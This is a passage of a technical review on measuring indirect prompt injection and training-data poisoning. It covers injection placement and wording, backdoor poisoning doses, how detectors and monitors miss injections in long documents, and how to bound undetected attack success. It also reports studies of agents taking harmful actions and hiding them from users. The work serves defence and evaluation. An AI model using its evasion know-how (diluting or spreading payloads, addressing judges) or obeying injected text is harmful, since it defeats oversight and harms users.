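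Recency can't be the whole explanation, because a similar pattern appears in Laya, which writes no text and takes no further steps. In the released model, one injected sentence succeeded on 35% of items when placed at the start of the text and 51% when placed at the end. In a version that Khan and Akhil P fine-tuned, the figures were 12% and 30%. A 300-word flood of sentences that named the wanted option and quoted its description reversed the pattern, succeeding on 50% of items when it came before the text but only 14% when it came after. The researchers didn't test why, but they suggest that the model may treat a flood placed first as the main content, or that the flood may push some of the real text out of the model's 512-token window.

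These results affect any test of cover length. As the document gets longer, an injection on the first page moves further from the model's answer, while one at the end stays close to it. Testers who choose different placements could therefore get different curves from the same model and the same doses.

### When the agent never reaches the instruction

Agents add another kind of position, the step at which the instruction appears. Rashidi studied ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and calling tools such as a calendar or a file reader. In each of 20 office scenarios, Rashidi planted an instruction in the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool. An attack succeeded if the agent passed the attacker's target, such as an email address, to a tool that could act on it. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, success fell from 60% to zero:

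| Tool carrying the instruction | Followed | Resisted | Never reached | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% |

The steep fall comes mostly from agents that finished before they reached the instruction. At each position from the second tool onwards, at least 13 of the 20 trials ended that way. Every scenario needed at most three tools, so an agent could reach a fourth or fifth only by making unnecessary calls. Among the trials that did reach the instruction, success was 12 of 18 at the first tool, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. Success may still decline at later tools, but the intervals are too wide to tell (25 to 84% for the second tool and 8 to 64% for the third).

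The same problem affects comparisons between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an instruction at any depth, but when the instruction was in the first tool's output, the model answered 9 of the 20 requests without calling a tool. It used tools and resisted in the other 11 trials, and the interval for 0 of 11 extends to 26%. Tasks that made it use tools more often might test its resistance better.

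Guo and colleagues avoid most of this problem by counting only runs in which the agent read the injection. They took one workflow task with four sources, such as chat messages and a wiki page, and had GPT-5.4 read them in all 24 possible orders. Over 1,440 runs, the injection succeeded 6.8% of the time when its source came first, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it came second, third and fourth. The intervals overlap, so the results show no clear effect of position. With success rates this low, though, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

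Longer tasks seemed to protect the agent. The attacks' success rate was 23.8% in coding tasks with one part, 12.2% in those with two or three parts, and 10.7% in those with four or five. However, the short tasks were not shortened versions of the long ones, so differences in content may also have contributed.

An operator who relied on the first-tool result might inspect only the first tool's output. That would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks in Rashidi's tests, but this proportion depends on using tasks that the agent could often finish early. In the file-theft scenarios, the agent usually had to open a file with its second tool, and attacks there succeeded 3 in 4 times, compared with 2 in 4 at the first tool.

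It also helps to record how an attack fails. In Guo and colleagues' tool-use tests, when GPT-4o read an injection but the attack failed, the model had ignored the instruction 81% of the time, refused it less than 1% of the time, and tried unsuccessfully to carry it out the remaining 18% of the time. A tester who records only successes would count those unsuccessful attempts as resistance, although a small change to the task might let them succeed.

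### More copies, or the right word

Before running their tests, Khan and Akhil P wrote down a prediction that more copies of an injected sentence would increase its success. It was wrong:

| Copies of the sentence | Released Laya | Fine-tuned Laya |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 30% |
| 2 | 49% | 25% |
| 4 | 43% | 21% |
| 8 | 44% | 18% |

The decline from 30% to 18% is too large to be due to chance, since each figure is based on about 490 items. For the released model, the safer conclusion is that repetition didn't help. The researchers suggest that a repeated sentence looks more like noise than content. They didn't compare the extra copies with neutral filler of the same length, and other filler also changed many of Laya's answers, so the added length may explain part of the decline.

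The choice of words mattered much more. All the options have names, such as "neutral" in a question about a review's sentiment, and the researchers tested what happens when an injection contains a name, a command or both:

| Text added | Released Laya | Fine-tuned Laya |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated word | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| A command that names no option | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| The option's name alone | 22.2% | 7.1% |
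| A statement that the answer is not that option | 31.9% | 3.4% |
| A casual mention of the option | 40.4% | 13.8% |
| The best of five commands that name the option | 66.0% | 37.1% |

A command had almost no effect unless it named an option. In the released model, naming an option had a large effect even when the sentence denied that it was the answer, so the model was not following an instruction in the ordinary sense. The fine-tuned version was much less affected by such denials and was vulnerable mainly when a command or a claim accompanied the name. Its training data included 109 examples of written injections, but it also differed from the released model in other ways, so those examples may not explain the improvement.

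In the released model, this puts the smallest effective dose for a decision encoder at a word or two on more than a fifth of the items. A monitor that looks for commands would find nothing to flag in a lone option name. Khan and Akhil P limit their conclusions to this type of model. Models that write text have no fixed list of options to match, so the effect of repeating an instruction to them needs a separate test.

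Averages can also hide differences between groups of documents. The main kinds of injected sentence succeeded on 30% of items in the development data, 13% of items with an unfamiliar set of 12 options, and 52% of items in languages other than English. If a tester changed the mix of documents between doses, that change alone could make the curve rise or fall.

### File format and file length

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found on real web pages. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, which made 1,300 runs per format. The plain text version is the page with its markup removed. The snapshot describes the page as a browser displays it, and the raw response includes the HTTP headers.

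| Format | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The errors occurred because some pages were too long for a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Those runs should not count as successful defence, because a model that returns an error hasn't resisted the injection. Leaving them out raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4% and the raw figure to about 0.3%, so errors alone don't explain the advantage of plain text. They could still distort the comparison, because they were most common in small models, which were also the easiest to manipulate and followed 8.0% of the injections on plain text.

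Khodayari and colleagues argue that markup helps the model resist an injection by showing that the passage is hidden or outside the main text. Stripping the markup removes these clues, so the injection looks like ordinary content. It also shortens the document, so the injection makes up a larger share of it. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, but adding harmless markup of the same length to the plain text would help to separate them. Conversion to plain text can also delete an injection in a header or comment, which would make plain text look safer than it is.

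Length seems to matter less than the kind of file. Guo and colleagues compared the lengths of 15 files in their coding tests with how often injections in them succeeded against GPT-5.4. Success rates were slightly lower in longer files, but not significantly so (rank correlation −0.34, p = 0.22). With only 15 files, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

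By contrast, GPT-5.4 followed an injected instruction to list the file system 86% of the time when it was in a README file, 30% in a data file and 19% in a code file. Developers put instructions for newcomers in README files, so an instruction there looks normal. A tester who used README files for short covers and data files for long ones would see compliance fall steeply with length even if length had no effect.

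### Training data as a contrast

An attacker's text can also reach a model during training, as in subliminal learning. This attack differs from indirect prompt injection, but it is useful here because researchers have run close to the full grid of experiments needed to separate the effect of the amount of attacker text from the effect of its share of the data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make each model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Larger models were trained on more clean data, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share. The researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of data.

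The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This 22-fold drop in share had little effect, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data.

The researchers found the same pattern with a different attack, in which the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. How the examples were spread across training batches had a smaller effect. The attack needed more examples when many fell into the same batch, perhaps because the model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Further training on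 clean data gradually weakened the attack. The number of examples again mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Three studies from 2026 show that a model's response to the dose depends on which outcome is measured. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poisoned data harms a model's ability to predict clean text, and found that the damage grew as a power of the poisoned share ε. They also prove that, under smooth conditions, the damage should grow as ε², because the clean model is at a minimum of its error. Evidence grows with the square of the density for the same reason. The measured exponents, however, were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but influential examples in the data.

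A model's opinions also shift gradually as the dose rises. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers added text from manipulated public discussions to make models favour one of two entities. In a 65-million-parameter model, the preference rose by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points when the planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the training tokens. Instruction tuning reduced these gains to 1.8, 5.5 and 7.4 points, and larger models kept a smaller proportion of the effect. If the corpus stays the same size, a larger share also means more planted text, so these figures don't show whether the share or the amount matters.

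The result can also depend on when the model is tested. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The researchers tried each attack 32 times and counted it as a success if any try worked. The success rate was 0.2% after the initial training and 20 to 24% after later stages. A tester who had stopped after the first stage would have called the model safe, though these figures come from a single training run.

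Under the square root law for batches, about 4.7 times as many poisoned documents can go undetected in a collection 22 times larger, when a pooled monitor judges the whole collection at once. The number needed for the gibberish attack stayed between 100 and 250, so the attack is easier to hide in a larger collection, even from a pooled monitor.

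## Measuring what the monitor misses as documents grow

An 11-word instruction that works on every undefended paper review does no harm if the monitor stops it. A tester can measure how often the monitor stops such instructions by scoring clean and injected versions of the same documents at several lengths. The scores come from a detector, the part of the monitor that examines the text, and detectors differ in what they measure.

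### Four kinds of detector

A trained classifier is a small language model fine-tuned on clean and injected text to estimate the probability of an attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a different study from LongPIBench, tested fifteen of them. The largest has 1.5 billion parameters, and they accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time. A paper of 8,000 words has about 10,000 tokens, so a 512-token classifier needs about 20 windows to read it. If the operator cuts the input off at the limit instead, the classifier reads only the first 5%.

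A known-answer test checks whether a document can distract a model. As Liu, Jia and colleagues explain in *DataSentinel* (2025), the operator tells a language model to repeat a secret random string and ignore the text that follows, then adds the document. If the model doesn't return the string, the operator concludes that the model obeyed something in the document. In their version, DataSentinel, they fine-tune the model to be more susceptible to injections, so that an injection is more likely to stop it from returning the string. *BASIS* (2026) found that the ordinary test performed near chance on Qwen3 models, because they returned the string whether or not the text contained an injection.

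Some detectors monitor a language model's internal state while it processes the document. They use either its attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, or its activations, on which developers can train a small classifier called a probe. A probe adds little computation when the model reading the document computes the activations anyway. The attention probe in *BASIS* separated clean and injected inputs almost perfectly in the paper's own tests.

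A judge is a general-purpose language model that the operator asks whether a text contains an injection. Its score is usually the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the first word of its answer. Because a judge follows instructions, an attacker can address it directly. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) added a sentence to each of about 210 malicious inputs, claiming the input was safe. This raised the judge's miss rate from 71% to 81%. For the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, a trained classifier from Meta, the miss rate fell from 56% to 4% because the added sentence itself looked like an attack.

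### One injected window among many

Suppose the monitor cuts a document into N windows and scores each one. The scores of clean windows are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an injection raises the score of one window by 5. For a single window, a shift that large is very strong evidence of an injection.

If the monitor averages the scores, the injection raises the average by only 5/N. Chance variation in the average shrinks too, but only to 1/√N, so the injection shifts the average by

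(5/N) / (1/√N) = 5/√N

standard deviations. With 1,000 windows, that is 0.16.

If the monitor takes the highest score instead, clean windows don't lower the injection's score, but the injection has to stand out from the highest clean score. A normal score exceeds a high value t with a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2), so about one of N clean windows exceeds t when N·e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln N). The highest clean score therefore grows very slowly, from about 2.1 at 10 windows to 3.7 at 1,000. The table compares the two monitors when each flags 1% of clean documents.

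| Windows | Shift in the average | Caught by the average | Typical clean maximum | Threshold for the maximum | Caught by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.58 | 23% | 2.1 | 3.1 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 3% | 3.0 | 3.7 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 1.5% | 3.7 | 4.3 | 77% |

At 1,000 windows, the averaging monitor catches barely more injected documents than it would by flagging 1% of them at random. The monitor that uses the maximum window score also gets worse as documents grow, but much more slowly. At a million windows, the highest window score in a clean document is typically 5.3, so the injection no longer stands out.

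Averaging scores across a document is sensible when the signal runs through the whole text. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-written Chinese text, averages scores over 512-token windows, and a text written entirely by a model should look artificial in most of them. Averaging works less well for short signals, as Google DeepMind found when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. Averaging diluted harmful content that took up a small part of the input, while a probe that weighted tokens by attention raised too many alarms on long inputs.

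### What spreading an instruction would change

The maximum is the better choice only when the injection affects few windows. If an attacker raised all 1,000 windows by 0.2 each, the average would shift by 6.3 standard deviations, almost certainly enough to detect the attack. Using the maximum would detect about 2% of such documents.

Statisticians study the cases in between as sparse mixtures. In the notation of *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), all clean scores come from a distribution F. Scores in an altered document come from (1 − ε)·F + ε·G, where ε is the share of altered windows and G is the distribution of their scores. To describe how rare and how strong the signal is, let ε = N^(−β), and let altered scores be higher than clean ones by √(2r·ln N). For normal scores, signals become detectable when r exceeds

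β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4, or

(1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1.

Above this boundary, the best test's error rates fall to zero as N grows. Below it, every test ends up doing little better than guessing.

With 1,000 windows, a single altered window corresponds to β = 1, and its score must rise by about 3.7, the typical clean maximum, to be detectable. Ten altered windows correspond to β = 2/3, and each score must rise by only about 1.5. An attacker who could divide the original injection evenly over ten windows would raise each score by 0.5, well below the boundary. The boundary describes very large N, so these figures are only a guide.

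Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed a test for signals of this kind from an idea of the statistician John Tukey. Of 1,000 clean windows, about 10 should have scores in the top 1% of the clean distribution, with a standard deviation of about 3. If 25 do, the count is 4.8 standard deviations too high, even if no single window looks alarming. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many levels and uses the largest excess. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that higher criticism reaches the detection boundary even when the signal's strength and the number of scores it affects are unknown. But the test assumes that the monitor knows the distribution of clean scores, which has to be estimated for real documents.

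A readable instruction has to stay mostly in one piece, so spreading a payload thinly is more practical when no passage has to work on its own, as in Gal's reworded abstracts.

### The price of windows

Every extra window is another chance of a false alarm. If each clean window has a probability p of being flagged and the errors are independent, a document with N windows triggers an alarm with probability

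1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a monitor reads an 8,000-word paper in 20 windows and wrongly flags each clean window with an independent probability of 1%, it will raise a false alarm on 18% of clean papers. To keep false alarms to 1% of clean papers, it could flag only about one clean window in 2,000.

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with DeFuse, a small classifier for injected instructions that wait for a trigger, such as the user saying "thanks". DeFuse scores 15-word windows, starting a new one every five words, and takes the highest score. The researchers tested it on 500 clean and 500 injected documents at each length, keeping the threshold at 0.5. They also report the AUROC, the probability that a random injected document scores higher than a random clean one. The fourth column of the table shows the formula's result for p = 2%.

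| Words | Windows in a clean document | Clean documents flagged | Formula with p = 2% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6% | 4% | 1.0000 |
| 100 | 18 | 31% | 30% | 0.9999 |
| 500 | 98 | 86% | 86% | 0.9996 |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98% | 98% | 0.9986 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% | 0.9978 |

A single value of p reproduces most of the rise, even though neighbouring windows share ten words and so are not independent. The detector itself hardly got worse: at 2,000 words, a threshold just high enough to pass every clean document in the test would have caught 97% of the injected ones. The main fault was that the threshold did not change with document length, but a tester who looked only at the false positive rate would have rejected the detector itself.

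The same arithmetic applies to an agent that screens the output of every tool. Liu replayed 97 AgentDojo tasks, which simulate banking, travel and office work, without any attack. The classifier PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs, including the message "Password updated." With about 3.5 outputs per task, it would have interrupted 60% of the tasks. The formula gives 71% if every task has 3.5 outputs, and the real figure is lower partly because some tasks have fewer.

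### When attacks are rare

Suppose one document in 10,000 is injected, and the monitor catches 90% of injected documents and flags 1% of clean ones. Among a million documents, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean documents. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct. In general, if a share π of documents is injected, the monitor catches a share t of them and flags a share f of clean documents, the share of correct flags (the precision) is

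π·t / (π·t + (1 − π)·f).

One in 10,000 is already more than ten times the share of web pages on which Khodayari and colleagues found injections.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows how much a test set can overstate a detector's precision. The calculated precision of a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier is 89% when one input in ten is an injection, 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. These figures imply that the classifier's false positive rate is about 1.3% of its detection rate. At one in 10,000, its precision would therefore be about 0.7%.

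Long documents make this worse. If the monitor in the first example applied its 1% false-positive rate to each of 20 windows of a document, it would flag 18% of clean documents, and only about one flag in 2,000 would be correct.

If one document in 10,000 contains an attack, a monitor that catches 90% of attacks needs a false positive rate of about 0.009% for half its flags to be correct. Ordinary tests are far too small to confirm a rate that low. By the Wilson interval, a test needs about 38,000 clean documents with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.01%. A test of 100 clean documents with no false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

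### Nine detectors on long documents

Liu and colleagues ran nine detectors on LongPIBench, using 100 synthetic documents for each task and the authority message as the injection. Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate, then the miss rate.

| Detector | What it uses | Papers | Résumés | Emails | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention | 43%, 3% | 35%, 0% | 43%, 21% | 23%, 19% |
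| PIShield | Activations | 0%, 34% | 0%, 45% | 0%, 85% | 0%, 13% |
| Known-answer test | Secret string | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| DataSentinel | Secret string, fine-tuned model | 100%, 0% | 99%, 0% | 77%, 14% | 54%, 0% |
| DeBERTa | Trained classifier | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| DistilBERT | Trained classifier | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| EVD | Embedding vector | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
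| Prompt Guard | Trained classifier | 4%, 62% | 0%, 42% | 1%, 98% | 0%, 37% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Trained classifier | 75%, 0% | 41%, 0% | 95%, 0% | 73%, 5% |

Four detectors each gave the same answer for every document, clean or injected, so their verdicts could not distinguish the two. PIShield on code changes was the only one of the 36 combinations with both error rates below 20%. The results on real documents were similar, and PIShield on code was again the only combination with both rates below 20% (0% and 18%).

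The known-answer results are a sharp reversal from the original *DataSentinel* tests, where false positives were close to zero and the miss rate was at most 7%. All four LongPIBench authors also worked on DataSentinel, so unfamiliarity with the detector probably doesn't explain the difference. Given a long clean document, the model may summarise or continue the text instead of repeating the string, and the test can't distinguish that from obeying an injection.

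Prompt Guard 2's false alarms are harder to explain. Liu found that both sizes of the classifier flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary clean passages of 80 to 220 words and 0.6% of clean tool outputs. Even at 0.6% per window, only about 21% of 40-window documents would trigger a false alarm, far below the 41 to 95% in LongPIBench. The two studies may have used different thresholds or ways of handling long inputs, or the clean documents in LongPIBench may contain something that triggers the classifier.

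Liu and colleagues also split the documents into segments and flagged a document if the detector flagged any segment. With larger segments, most detectors missed more injections but raised fewer false alarms. Smaller segments had the opposite effect, and no size gave any detector a good balance. The earlier arithmetic predicts roughly this if the threshold for each segment stays the same, because smaller segments dilute the injection less but create more chances for a false alarm. The test therefore doesn't show that splitting documents is useless. DeFuse also flagged almost every long clean document at a fixed threshold, yet its scores separated clean from injected documents well. LongPIBench reports error rates at only one setting per detector, so we can't tell from them which other detectors have the same problem.

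### Length or surroundings

A document can also protect an injection in ways other than dilution. Biswas took instructions with no harmful wording, such as a request to answer in another language, and scored them alone and inside a document. The average score from ProtectAI v2, a trained classifier, fell from 0.523 alone to 0.070 inside a document. Both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 gave the instructions a score of at most 0.05 even when they stood alone, so a document could lower those scores very little.

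To separate the effect of length from that of content, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI v2 gave the instructions an average score of 0.007 in the coherent document and 0.600 in the padding. Padding slightly raised the score, so length alone doesn't explain the drop at this scale. The coherent prose made the instructions look harmless. But 600 characters is only about 100 words, so the result doesn't rule out dilution in much longer documents.

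In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested guardrails on longer texts, though these guardrails look for harmful content rather than injected instructions. They placed a short harmful passage among harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 words to 32,000. The share of harmful inputs caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points across the 15 configurations tested. WildGuard's share fell from 86% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 84% to 69%.

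Chen and colleagues then repeated the harmful passage to fill the same lengths, which removes dilution but keeps the length. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% when harmless text filled the space. They conclude that dilution causes most of the drop in detection. The control may understate the effect of length, though, because each copy also gives the guardrail another chance to detect the passage.

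Measurements inside six of the guardrails support the researchers' conclusion. As the harmless text grew, the guardrails' attention to the harmful passage at the final decision fell by a factor of three to five. Detection rose from 48% to 70% when the researchers restricted the guardrails' view to the harmful passage, but dropped to 24% when they left only an equal amount of random harmless text visible, so shortening the input helped only if the harmful passage remained.

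### Thresholds on unfamiliar data

Biswas also tested how detectors perform on documents when an operator sets their thresholds on short standalone prompts, allowing 1% false positives on clean ones. ProtectAI v2 flagged 40% of clean documents and missed 69% of those with a harmless-looking instruction. Its AUROC on documents was 0.42, worse than guessing, so a different threshold could not have fixed the problem.

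A Qwen2.5-7B judge failed instead because its threshold was too high for documents. It missed 80.5% of the same attacks and flagged only 0.1% of clean documents, but its scores separated attacks from clean documents fairly well (AUROC 0.909). Reporting only miss rates would have made the two failures look alike.

Biswas placed the instruction at the end of each document and cut the classifiers' inputs at 512 tokens, which could have removed the instruction from longer documents and inflated the classifiers' miss rates. Biswas also stresses that the detectors were confident when they missed, with average attack probabilities of at most 1% for missed attacks. For the three classifiers, that follows largely from their thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028, because any attack they missed had to score below the threshold.

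The misses mattered in practice. When Biswas gave the injected documents to two undefended Qwen2.5 models, 41% of the attacks worked on one and 43% on the other. For ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2, attacks that the detector missed worked about as often as those it caught.

A detector can also score well because the test resembles its training data. Liu set each classifier's threshold to give 1% false positives on each benchmark. PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code questions, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Szczepaniak and colleagues found that PIGuard caught only 1.2% of injected tool outputs at about the same false positive rate. The best classifier on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% there and 38% on BIPIA. Its developers had trained it on text resembling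 what agents read.

Training on the wording of an attack made little difference to whether PIGuard caught it. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks from another collection, but as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside product records from a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks it had trained on and 56% of the others. False positives were more consistent than detection, and classifiers that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo tended to raise many on the shop and airline records of a second agent benchmark too. But ProtectAI v2, which flagged 0.5% of clean web pages, flagged 30% and 67% of the clean outputs in the two agent benchmarks. An operator who calibrated it on web pages would have badly underestimated how many false alarms it would raise on tool outputs.

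*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that no family of detectors was consistently best at every length, and that some detectors caught long, explicit attacks but missed short ones. An average over a test set of mixed lengths hides these differences, so testers should report error rates separately for each range of lengths.

A modest change in the data can shift the false positive rate. Khan and Akhil P at Intel tested six checks that flag suspicious answers from a fine-tuned version of Laya. They set each check's threshold to give 5% false positives on clean data, then applied it to an unfamiliar list of options and to other languages. They report rates for four of the checks on this new data, ranging from 8% to 18%. The new data had only 220 items, so the 95% interval for the 8% rate is about 5 to 12%, and that increase could be small or due to chance. The interval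 for the 18% rate is about 14 to 24%, clearly above the 5% target.

The check with 8% false alarms was also the best at detecting injected sentences. It deletes the options' names from the text and measures how much Laya's answer changes. Its AUROC was 0.95 on injected sentences that the researchers had set aside while developing their defences. It scored only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on floods of neutral text and on character edits such as adding invisible characters. These attacks don't depend on naming an option, so deleting the names doesn't undo them. A check for low confidence in Laya's answer did better on these attacks, with an AUROC of 0.84, but reached only 0.69 on injected sentences.

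## Estimating undetected successes over many attempts

The undetected success rate is the share of injected documents that escape the monitor and also get the reading model to obey their instructions. It equals the monitor's miss rate m times the attack success rate s only if escaping the monitor and persuading the model are unrelated. Suppose tests show that a monitor misses half of all injected documents and that the model obeys 40% of the instructions it reads. The undetected success rate would then be 20% if the two were unrelated, but the operator can't tell from these results whether they are.

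The monitor's miss rate, m, and the rate at which the model obeys, s, may well be related, since both depend on the wording. Suppose attackers write half of their instructions as blunt commands and half as polite requests, and the monitor misses 10% of the commands and 90% of the requests. If the model obeys 60% of the commands and 20% of the requests, the undetected success rate is (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%)/2, or 12%. If it obeys 20% of the commands and 60% of the requests, the rate is 28%. In both cases m is 50% and s is 40%. In the second case, an attacker who discovers that polite requests work better will send only those and succeed undetected 54% of the time. A rate measured on a mix of attacks can therefore greatly underestimate the success of an attacker who uses only the best of them.

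The exact undetected success rate is

U = m·s + φ·√( m(1 − m)·s(1 − s) ),

where φ is the correlation, across injected documents, between escaping the monitor and succeeding. To measure φ, a tester has to run the same documents through both the monitor and the model, and it is then simpler to count the undetected successes directly. Many published tests report only m and s, but these still limit U:

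max(0, m + s − 1) ≤ U ≤ min(m, s).

The upper limit holds because every undetected success is both a miss and a success. For the lower limit, suppose 80% of all the documents escape the monitor and 70% of all the documents work on the model. These shares add up to 150%, so at least 50% of the documents must do both.

### The limits on long documents

In the paper-review task of LongPIBench, the authority message worked on all 100 papers when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no defence. PIShield, the detector that uses activations, missed the message in 34% of papers and raised no false alarms. Because s is 100% here, both limits equal the miss rate, and the undetected success rate is 34% whatever the correlation. The 95% interval for sampling error runs from about 25% to 44%.

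The estimates for the other tasks are less clear, partly because Liu and colleagues report two success rates for the same undefended model on emails and code changes, one from their comparison of attacks and one from their comparison of defences. The table combines each rate with PIShield's miss rate.

| Task | Miss rate | Success, attack comparison | Limits on U | Success, defence comparison | Limits on U |
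|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 34% | 100% | 34% | 100% | 34% |
| Résumés | 45% | 100% | 45% | 100% | 45% |
| Emails | 85% | 70% | 55–70% | 97% | 82–85% |
| Code changes | 13% | 87% | 0–13% | 94% | 7–13% |

The defence comparison uses Llama's baselines without an attack, but its success rates are identical to those for Qwen3-8B in the attack comparison. This may be a copying error. Until somebody resolves it, the undetected success rate, U, could be anywhere from 55 to 85% for emails. The discrepancy hardly matters for code changes, because the detector's miss rate keeps U at or below 13% either way.

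### Caught attacks can be the better ones

A public contest provides the best evidence that the correlation can be large. In the contest, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 participants wrote emails meant to make an AI email assistant send an unauthorised message. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, escape any detector and make the assistant call its email tool with the right address and content. Participants knew which defences they faced.

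In the main phase, about 180,000 emails reached the assistant undetected, and 3,000 of them (1.7%) achieved the full goal. The defences flagged another 183,000, of which 21,400 (11.7%) would have achieved it. The miss rate was therefore about 50%, and the success rate across all emails, flagged or not, was 6.7%. Multiplying these rates gives 3.3%, four times the true undetected success rate of 0.8%. The correlation between evading detection and achieving the goal is only about −0.2 (φ), but even a modest correlation can matter a lot when successes are rare.

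Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal, but some of the gap may have other causes. The totals cover 40 combinations of task, model and defence. In some, the only defence was spotlighting, which marks the email text so that the model can recognise it as data but flags nothing. One of the two models, Phi-3, almost never carried out the attack under spotlighting when it had to read many emails. Those failures count as undetected, so they lower the success rate of undetected emails without showing a trade-off. The correlation between evasion and success can also be close to zero, as it was for two of the detectors that Biswas tested.

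Measuring the monitor's miss rate only on attacks that work also avoids the problem, because multiplying s by that rate gives U exactly. The contest's organisers did something close to this by replaying 25,323 emails from the main phase that had triggered the email tool, though not always with the right address and content. A text classifier missed 40% of them. TaskTracker, a probe that compares a model's activations before and after it reads the email, missed 24%, and a language-model judge missed 0.6%. For a second phase, the organisers blocked close copies of earlier attacks and strengthened the defences. The same classifier missed 57% of the 3,688 tool-triggering emails from that phase, and the judge missed 3.5%. Participants had aimed many of these emails at other defences, so the judge might miss more if every attacker targeted it.

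The replay also shows that detectors make correlated errors. The classifier, the judge and two versions of TaskTracker together missed 0.2% of the main-phase attacks. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed about 0.007%. The expected overlap between the two versions of TaskTracker can't account for the whole difference.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt independently has probability p of an undetected success, the chance of at least one in k attempts is

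1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding undetected, an attacker has a 39% chance of at least one undetected success after 100 attempts and a 50% chance after about 138. At 8.5% per attempt, the chance is 59% after 10 attempts and first exceeds 50% on the eighth.

These two rates, the lowest and highest among 13 models, are those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They come from a competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran with several AI companies and two government institutes and describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In a typical one, an assistant is sorting a user's email, and a planted message tells it to mark a notice of an urgent contract deadline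 as read.

In 34 of the scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to conceal the attack from the user. The published rates therefore already combine taking the harmful action with hiding it from a user who sees only the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives the published 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed only 24% of its harmful actions, which, given its published rate, implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. These rates don't measure how many attacks would escape a separate monitor that reads the incoming document.

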